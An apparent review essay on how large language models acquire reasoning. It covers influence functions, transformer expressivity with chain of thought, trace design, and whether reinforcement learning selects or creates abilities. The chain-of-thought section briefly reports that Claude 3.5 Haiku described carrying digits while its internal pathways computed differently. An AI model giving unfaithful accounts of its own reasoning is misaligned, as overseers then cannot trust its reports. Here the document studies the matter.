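Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents behind the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the answers, which would cost far too much. The researchers instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect from gradients:

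influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and H describes how the training loss curves around θ. −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the parameters would shift if the document had slightly more weight in training. Multiplying by ∇f converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability.

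The researchers sampled five million documents (2.5 billion tokens) from the pretraining text and scored them against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations.

A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions that had different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Nor did most pairs in a control set that resembled the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. The researchers also searched each question's 500 most influential documents for the answer:

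| Questions whose answer appeared | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found missing answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, in documents that ranked below the top 500. Documents near the top more often showed a method, such as a JavaScript function that divides y₂ − y₁ by x₂ − x₁. Code or formulas for the slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

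The finding fits the idea that models learn procedures from text and apply them to new numbers. It is weaker evidence for general reasoning, because the correlations mostly disappeared between different kinds of problem. For example, a document that helped with slopes did not tend to help with linear equations. Ruis and colleagues also attribute some of the correlation to how the steps are formatted. Their sample covers only a small part of the pretraining text, so it could miss rare documents with a larger influence, although they consider this unlikely. The method treats attention as fixed and measures influence only through the feed-forward parameters, which may matter because some kinds of reasoning seem to depend on attention.

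Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives a philosophical account of how a model could extract a procedure from many documents. Pietsch argues that training on varied text works like an experiment in which a scientist changes one circumstance at a time. In word problems about shopping, changing a price changes the total, but changing the shopkeeper's name does not. A model that sees enough variation can learn which words make a difference to the continuation. This would explain why variety matters as well as quantity, as it did for the taxi models, which learned a much better map from random walks than from shortest routes. But text does not vary one circumstance at a time, and Pietsch's argument does not establish how closely gradient descent follows the method.

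### What a single pass cannot compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of consecutive operations in each pass. A longer prompt adds operations that run in parallel, but it doesn't add consecutive ones. Some problems seem to need more consecutive operations as the input grows.

Three cups stand in a row in the order ABC. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. The final arrangement therefore can't be found just by counting how often each swap occurs. Order doesn't matter in a sum, so a layer can combine all the numbers at once. With five or more cups, researchers know of no way to work out the result of an arbitrarily long list of rearrangements in a fixed number of parallel steps.

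Theorists describe this limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Each gate in these circuits may take any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. A single transformer pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey these and later results. For an input of length n, the main ones are:

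| Number of written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any process with a fixed set of states, such as tracking cups |
| About n² | Whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The text the transformer writes serves as the memory, with each token recording the symbol written and the direction moved in one step. To work out which symbol the machine reads next, the transformer uses attention to add up the past movements to get the current position, find the last time the machine was there, and copy the symbol it wrote.

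This construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. The limits on a single pass also depend on TC⁰ being smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has proved this. If the two classes were equal, written steps might not be necessary in principle for any of the problems in the table.

Experiments on small networks match the theory well. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to combine long lists of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60. Models that wrote the running result after every item were always correct, for lists of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from random guessing. Models without written steps could follow only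 about the first 8 items with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

### Why "can" is weaker than "does"

A model also has to learn which steps to write. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that even a linear next-token predictor, a very simple model, can learn this from suitable text. For any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, there is a dataset of worked examples from which such a predictor can learn to approximate the function.

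For example, the exclusive-or function returns 1 if exactly one of two bits, x₁ and x₂, is 1. No single linear rule with a threshold can compute it, but two such rules in a row can. The model first writes a token a, which is 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then writes the answer, which is 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2a is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. For the bits (1, 1), a is 1 and x₁ + x₂ − 2a is 0, so the answer is 0. For (1, 0), a is 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 2a is 1, so the answer is 1. Any efficient program breaks down into steps like these. Because the training text includes the result of every step, the model only has to learn one simple rule at a time.

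Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens needed the length complexity, and proves that more powerful predictors sometimes need fewer. But using fewer steps makes each one harder to learn. For example, when the task is to determine whether an unknown subset of bits contains an odd number of 1s, a predictor that handles k bits at once shortens the chain by a factor of about k, while the resources needed to learn each step grow exponentially with k.

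Malach also showed that detailed steps can make up for a simple architecture, by training a network with 775 million parameters and no attention to multiply four-digit numbers. Its training text spelled out the whole multiplication procedure. On pairs of numbers it had not seen, the network got 96.9% of the answers exactly right, compared with 1.2% for GPT-3.5, a much more general model that had no such training.

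The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, but not that human writing contains it. Writers skip steps that they consider obvious and rarely record how they found a solution. The guarantee also covers only problems of the same length and kind as the training examples, not longer sums or new domains. Small errors also accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently, completes a thousand steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

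Gradient descent can also miss a solution that the network could represent. He and colleagues tested a set of rearrangements that a shallow circuit can handle, but transformers without written steps reached only about 25% accuracy on long lists. In another test, models trained to write only some of the running results did no better than chance on the original task. A shortage of depth can't explain this, since networks with the same four layers could follow about 30 items when trained with the result at every position.

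Larger language models show the same gap between theory and practice. He et al. described the five-object task in words, as a series of rotations of an object, and gave the models a table of what each rotation does. In theory, one lookup per rotation is enough. Qwen3-32B, an open model trained to write long chains of thought, was right 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% with eight. Beyond eight, no model they tested scored above 7.5%.

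### Efficient traces and predictable ones

In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) found that small transformers did not learn best from the shortest correct solutions. They trained the models to find the route with the lowest total weight through a layered network, with up to seven layers and six points per layer. Each training example contained the network, a trace of the search and the best route.

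The efficient traces worked through the network one layer at a time, recording the best route to each point before moving on. The inefficient traces followed one route to its end, then backtracked, revising earlier results whenever a better route to a point turned up. They averaged 58 steps, compared with 33 for the efficient traces. With the same total number of training tokens, models that learned from the inefficient traces saw fewer examples but did better on new networks. Models trained without any trace failed on the larger networks.

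Length alone does not explain this. When the researchers repeated every step of the efficient traces, bringing the average to 65 steps, accuracy fell slightly. Traces that mixed the two search orders at random were also longer than the efficient ones, but models learned less from them. The models that did best were also the most confident in their next-token predictions. A search that follows one route usually continues from the point it has just reached, so the next step is easy to predict.

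This result is hard to interpret because the efficient search chose at random which point to continue from within a layer, and no model can predict a random choice. Using a fixed order within each layer would show how much of the gap comes from those choices and how much from the search strategy itself. The link with confidence is also only a correlation, and the task used an artificial language.

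The experiment suggests that polished proofs in natural text may be poor training data for a next-token predictor. A line such as "Consider the function g" can lead to the shortest proof of a theorem, but a reader can't predict g from the lines above it. An explanation based on training text therefore has to specify what the steps look like, since a corpus could be full of correct reasoning that is hard to learn from.

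### Whether a chain of thought is reasoning

In 2025, Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models trained to write long chains of thought only appeared to reason, because their accuracy collapsed completely on puzzles above a certain difficulty. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay contrasts this criticism with later successes, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May 2026.

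A collapse in accuracy on larger puzzles doesn't prove that a model lacks the right procedure, because occasional errors add up over many moves. One of Apple's puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that follows the right procedure and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 discs, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. Such a model would still have a real weakness, since it could not reliably carry out a procedure it knows.

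Later results show that models can work around that weakness, though they still have it. For instance, computer checking can catch mistakes that would otherwise be almost certain in a very long proof. These successes refute the claim that the systems can only solve familiar or simple problems, but they don't show how much of the reasoning happens in the written chain.

He and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with four open reasoning models. They let each model write its reasoning chain, then replaced the chain with filler and made the model answer immediately. On a standard set of 500 competition-style problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on a harder competition from 2024. Shuffling the words in the chain lowered accuracy as much as replacing it with filler, but shuffling whole sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5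 points.

The researchers shuffled the sentences only after the model had finished writing, when the answer was usually somewhere in the text and the model only had to find it. The sentence result therefore does not mean that the order of the steps is irrelevant. When the researchers kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 problems, the model answered 33% of the problems correctly, and the kept half already stated the answer for 38% of them. So the model relies on the chain for its final answer, mostly by reading the result from it.

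These experiments also cannot show that the lost accuracy reflects a limit on fixed-depth computation. The theory concerns inputs of growing length, and nobody knows how well a single pass could do on a fixed set of competition problems. Filler is unlike the text that normally precedes a model's answer, and that difference could itself lower accuracy.

A chain of thought can be necessary and still misdescribe how the model works. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described doing addition by carrying the 1, but its internal pathways had combined an estimate with a memorised last digit. He and colleagues state that none of their theorems require a chain to be faithful, or even readable by people. Chains of thought often count as reasoning if the term means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that depend on each other, but often don't if it means that the written words report the model's actual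 reasons.

### How written steps and geometry could both matter

A chain of thought consists of many passes through the same layers, joined by written tokens. The text-based account explains how the passes connect, while the geometry argument concerns the computation within each pass. To add 4817 and 2965 in writing, a model has to work out that 7 + 5 is 12, write the 2, carry the 1 and move to the next column. A small geometric operation or a memorised table could supply each one-digit sum, and the model could reuse it for numbers of any length as long as it can keep finding the right column.

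This makes link 5 easier to satisfy, because a single pass only needs a mechanism for one step that recurs in many problems, not for the whole problem. Writing out the steps also helps with two-hop questions, such as the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Once the model writes "Texas", the word enters the next pass at the first layer, so the model only has to find the capital of Texas.

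Malach's linear predictor shows that a model does not need rich internal geometry when the text spells out every step. But real text skips steps. For example, a textbook may go straight from 2x + 1 = 7 to x = 3, and a model that learns to predict the 3 has to do the subtraction and division internally. The more the text leaves out, the more the model has to compute in each forward pass, and the more the arrangement of its representations is likely to matter.

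Neither account explains how a model chooses a useful step when many are possible. Prystawski and colleagues' networks could reach the target by wandering among 100 variables, but a proof can have far more valid next lines than that, and most of them don't help complete it. Imitating text teaches a model which lines people tend to write next, but this helps only to the extent that people have written down how they search, including their failed attempts.

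## What reinforcement learning adds to next-token training

A model can learn how to search from written examples. Reinforcement learning can also train it on its own searches, if something checks the results. Some of the reasoning that people credit to next-token training may therefore come from this later stage.

### How the training works

In the usual setup, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the rewarded ones.

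GRPO, a popular method, scores each solution by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution scores 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of every token in a solution according to that solution's score. If all eight solutions fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight solutions fail in 92% of groups.

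In STaR, a simpler method, the model writes solutions, a checker discards the incorrect ones, and the model trains on the rest with the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

### Learning parity from rare demonstrations

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study a case where next-token training teaches a model a method that it then hardly uses. The task, parity, is to determine whether a list of d bits contains an odd number of 1s. A fraction p of the training examples give the running parity after each bit, and the rest give only the answer. For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the long version is "1, 1, 0, 1, 1" and the short version is "1".

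Each step of a long example is easy because it only combines the previous result with one new bit, while a short example requires the whole answer in one prediction. Knowing 49 of 50 bits still leaves both answers equally likely, so a rule that uses only some of the bits does not lower the loss. Researchers believe that standard networks need exponentially many short examples to learn parity, although even a shallow transformer could represent the function.

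With 50 bits and p = 0.25, the researchers' transformers did no better than chance after 12.8 million examples when they always wrote the most probable token (greedy decoding). They had still learned the long method, because they wrote a long, correct solution a quarter of the time when the researchers sampled tokens according to their probabilities. Otherwise they wrote a short guess, which was right half the time, so their accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. Next-token training had taught them to match the proportions of long and short examples in the data, and most examples were short.

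Greedy decoding fails at the second token, where the model either continues or stops. A long solution always starts with the first bit, and a short guess equals that bit half the time. If long solutions have probability p = 0.25, the output starts with the first bit with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.625. After that bit, the model continues with probability 0.25/0.625 = 0.4 and stops with probability 0.6. Continuing is more probable than stopping only when p exceeds 1/3, which is close to the threshold in the experiments.

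Reinforcement learning raises the share of long solutions, p. Long solutions are always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so keeping only correct solutions doubles the odds of a long one in each round. One round raises p from 0.25 to 0.4, which is past the threshold. Starting from p = 0.01, passing it takes six rounds. In the experiments, accuracy rose quickly from chance to 100%, while the typical response grew from 1 token to 50. The written steps helped here because they were easier to learn, although written steps also let a transformer compute things that a single pass cannot.

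Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simpler model, a series of linear predictors trained with STaR and a reward that checks the whole chain. The total number of training steps across the two stages grows only polynomially with d, provided that the share of long demonstrations is not exponentially small. A share of 1/d² (one example in 2,500 for 50 bits) is enough, but 2⁻ᵈ (about one in 10¹⁵) is not.

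Pretraining still has to teach the long method first. When reinforcement learning started too early, responses could grow longer without becoming correct. With seven-digit multiplication and 10% long demonstrations, pretraining never taught the method, so reinforcement learning failed too. With five-digit numbers and 25% long demonstrations, greedy accuracy was near zero before reinforcement learning and rose rapidly afterwards. Someone who looked only at greedy accuracy would wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning had created the ability.

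The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Next-token training left it less accurate than a model that had seen worked solutions to every problem. Reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap, even after one pass through the examples, and then raised the model's accuracy further. By the end, its solutions no longer resembled those in the examples, and the researchers suspect it was drawing on its original pretraining. They saw similar gains with two other Llama models on a harder benchmark, but they believe Meta had already trained those models heavily on that benchmark.

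The theory assumes that the training text contains complete, correct demonstrations of the task. That may be reasonable for school mathematics, but no such demonstrations exist for an unsolved problem.

### What base models can solve with many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only selects ones the base model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

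Suppose that a base model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on six of them and never solves the other four. The expected scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 54% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its reinforcement-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

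Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that one base model solved. It is also nearly impossible to pass a set of tests for computer code by guessing.

Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every number of attempts. Since distillation is next-token training, the comparison suggests that training on new text can extend the range of problems a model can solve more than rewarding solutions it already produces does.

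Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. One coding model they tested had 832 steps of reinforcement learning, whereas Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps.

Evidence from October 2026 mostly supports selection. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the ones they started from and divided the gains into three parts: finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means reaching an answer before the token limit, and reliability means being right more often after finishing. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus any loss in the other direction. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. At higher limits, the gain was mainly in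 reliability.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Eight attempts is a lenient test for calling an ability new, so such a small gain is good evidence for selection. Only five of 144 apparent new successes in physics (3.5%) held up when Yang resampled the models or read the solutions. But the starting models already wrote long chains of thought, which they had learned partly through distillation, so the results do not show what reinforcement learning would add to an ordinary base model.

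### A few decisions and a few features

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's top token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain.

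Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain on its own. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so the mixture kept more of the base model's variety.

In the simplest version of selection, training makes already probable solutions more probable. Zhang and colleagues tested this with power sampling, which raises the base model's probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them. Two solutions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would end up at about 0.84 and 0.16. Power sampling helped on an easier benchmark but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. With the same opening word, using the base model's top choices where the base and trained models disagreed reached 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choices. Reinforcement learning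 therefore changed some decisions to ones the base model would not usually make, but the base model could write nearly everything that followed.

The changes inside a model can be small too. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model across 13 checkpoints. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on vectors from all the checkpoints, so each feature kept the same direction throughout. Most of the change occurred gradually in about ten features. The largest shift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The features that grew stronger marked arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and the start of new steps. Those that grew weaker included features for the objects and units in a problem.

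Adding the directions of the strengthened features to the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% under a grader that required a particular answer format, compared with 17.5% for reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored formatting, so most of this gain came from formatting answers correctly. After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy under the grader that ignored formatting rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that longer training also improved the reasoning.

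In a related model, Du and colleagues found 29 grade-school problems that greedy decoding got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once within 64 attempts. If larger models behave the same way, any geometry their reasoning depends on comes mostly from pretraining. But the autoencoder learned its features from vectors at the end of the prompt, so it could miss changes that appear only while a model writes its solution.

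### Building new procedures from known steps

The best evidence that reinforcement learning creates new reasoning strategies comes from an artificial language in which researchers can check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small transformer on chains of rewriting rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long word to a single symbol, and its reward depended on reaching the right one.

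On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed. The model could solve them only by finding shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". Pretraining contained no such shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. During reinforcement learning, the model first became more reliable with the original rules, then began to find shortcuts and reuse them.

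Training only on successful solutions improved results faster at first but soon levelled off. A successful solution can contain a harmless invalid step, and training on that solution teaches the model the invalid step along with the useful ones. GRPO also uses failed solutions, so it makes a step less likely if it occurs more often in them than in successful ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. On 7 of 9 test circuits, the model applied a kind of shortcut that its training had never required, by recombining steps it had already learned.

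The token limit exaggerates these results. The pretrained model had learned the individual rules, so it might have solved more of the hard problems with a higher limit, and Yang would count such a gain as finishing. The results also depended heavily on the pretraining text. Reinforcement learning reliably produced shortcuts only when that text contained runs of consecutive reductions, and text with the same proportion of reductions but fewer such runs was not enough.

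Selecting better steps can also produce solutions that the base model would almost never write, even though it could already produce each step. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the base model has a 10% chance of choosing each one correctly. It would complete the proof once in ten billion attempts on average, so no realistic pass@k test would detect the ability. If practice on shorter problems raises each chance to 90%, the model completes the proof about 35% of the time.

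*Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that a task can be learnable even when the base model never produces a complete solution. It cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned through reinforcement learning to combine skills they already had, then combined skills in new settings. It also cites Qin and colleagues, who found that training mostly improved execution, while weak planning still blocked progress on less familiar problems.

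The outcome also depends on the reward and the starting point. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that behaviours with negligible probability in the base model are hard to discover, but that the model can learn them if rewards are frequent and accurate enough. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models at different stages of pretraining and improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised training on solutions came first, reinforcement learning mainly sharpened what the model already did. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to rule out the crossover that Yue and colleagues saw, which sometimes appeared only at hundreds of attempts.

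### Rewarding the prediction of text

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to predict the next token. In reinforcement pre-training, a method from Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), the model writes a chain of thought before predicting the next token of an existing text, and receives a reward if the prediction is correct. When a textbook goes straight from 2x + 1 = 7 to x = 3, the model can earn the reward by working out the missing steps.

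Dong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, concentrating on tokens that were hard to predict. On the hardest tokens in new passages, the trained model was 23.8% accurate, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting directly. Its accuracy on a separate set of reasoning questions rose from 51.2% to 56.3%. Ordinary next-token training on the same text instead lowered the original model's accuracy on those questions to 10.7%, perhaps because the polished solutions taught it to stop writing long chains of thought.

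The starting model had already learned to reason through distillation, so the results do not show that a model could learn to reason this way from scratch. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model writes eight chains of thought, potentially thousands of tokens long, to learn from one short continuation. Even so, the results show that the training method can matter as much as the choice of text.

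### Which mathematics the models do well

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A few days later, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers discussed them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). He observed that the most famous AI results up to then had almost all been examples or counterexamples, meaning objects with some property, such as the first "non-sofic" group, rather than proofs that something always holds.

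Gowers doubted that the models have a special talent for finding examples. They know a great deal of mathematics and can keep trying after many failures, which helps with some ways of searching for examples. Experts who looked closely at the solutions often found that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable human expert could have found it with a small hint. This resembles a high pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) combined with a reliable way to recognise success.

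Making many attempts is not enough when a search has too many branches. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ paths. Someone who can reject all but two options at each step has only about a million paths left. Gowers calls the ability to sense which directions are promising a "nose", and thought the models did not yet have it to the same degree as people. ChatGPT often replied that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, sometimes five times in a row without obvious progress.

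Published proofs leave out failed attempts, so next-token training offers few examples of this judgement. Gowers points out that mathematicians learn much of it by doing research, which is closer to reinforcement learning. But a model that can search very quickly gains less from giving up bad directions early. Gowers suggests testing whether penalising a model for exploring too many dead ends would change which problems it can solve.

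The Riemann hypothesis concerns every nontrivial zero of the zeta function, so Claude's proof in November does not fit the pattern of examples and counterexamples. Gowers had expected rapid progress, and he proposed a harder test of whether models had caught up with people, which was whether they could produce proofs by surprising new methods that seem natural in hindsight. Mathematicians cannot yet tell whether the Riemann proof contains such a method.

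An explanation of these results must therefore cover how models choose an approach, as well as what they know and how many attempts they can make. Pretraining is the obvious source of the knowledge, but reinforcement learning is a more plausible source of the ability to choose well. The finding that a few decisions account for most of the gain on competition problems is consistent with this, although one of those decisions, beginning with "Alright", involves little mathematical insight.

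### What each answer would mean for next-token training

If reinforcement learning mostly selects among steps the model can already produce, we would still need to explain why training on text makes correct steps likely enough to be useful on problems that the text does not contain. Geometry, compression and worked examples would all remain possible explanations. Pachocki takes a similar position, describing most other methods as "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor.

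If reinforcement learning builds new procedures, next-token training would account for only part of a model's generalisation to reasoning. The rest would come from the choice of practice problems, the checker and the model's own attempts. A geometric mechanism in a finished model could then come from either stage of training.

For small open models, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning selects individual steps the base model can already produce and builds some longer procedures. It is much less clear how far this applies to the strongest systems, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the base versions of their leading models. Outside researchers therefore cannot test how often the base model behind the Riemann proof would have found the key steps without further training.
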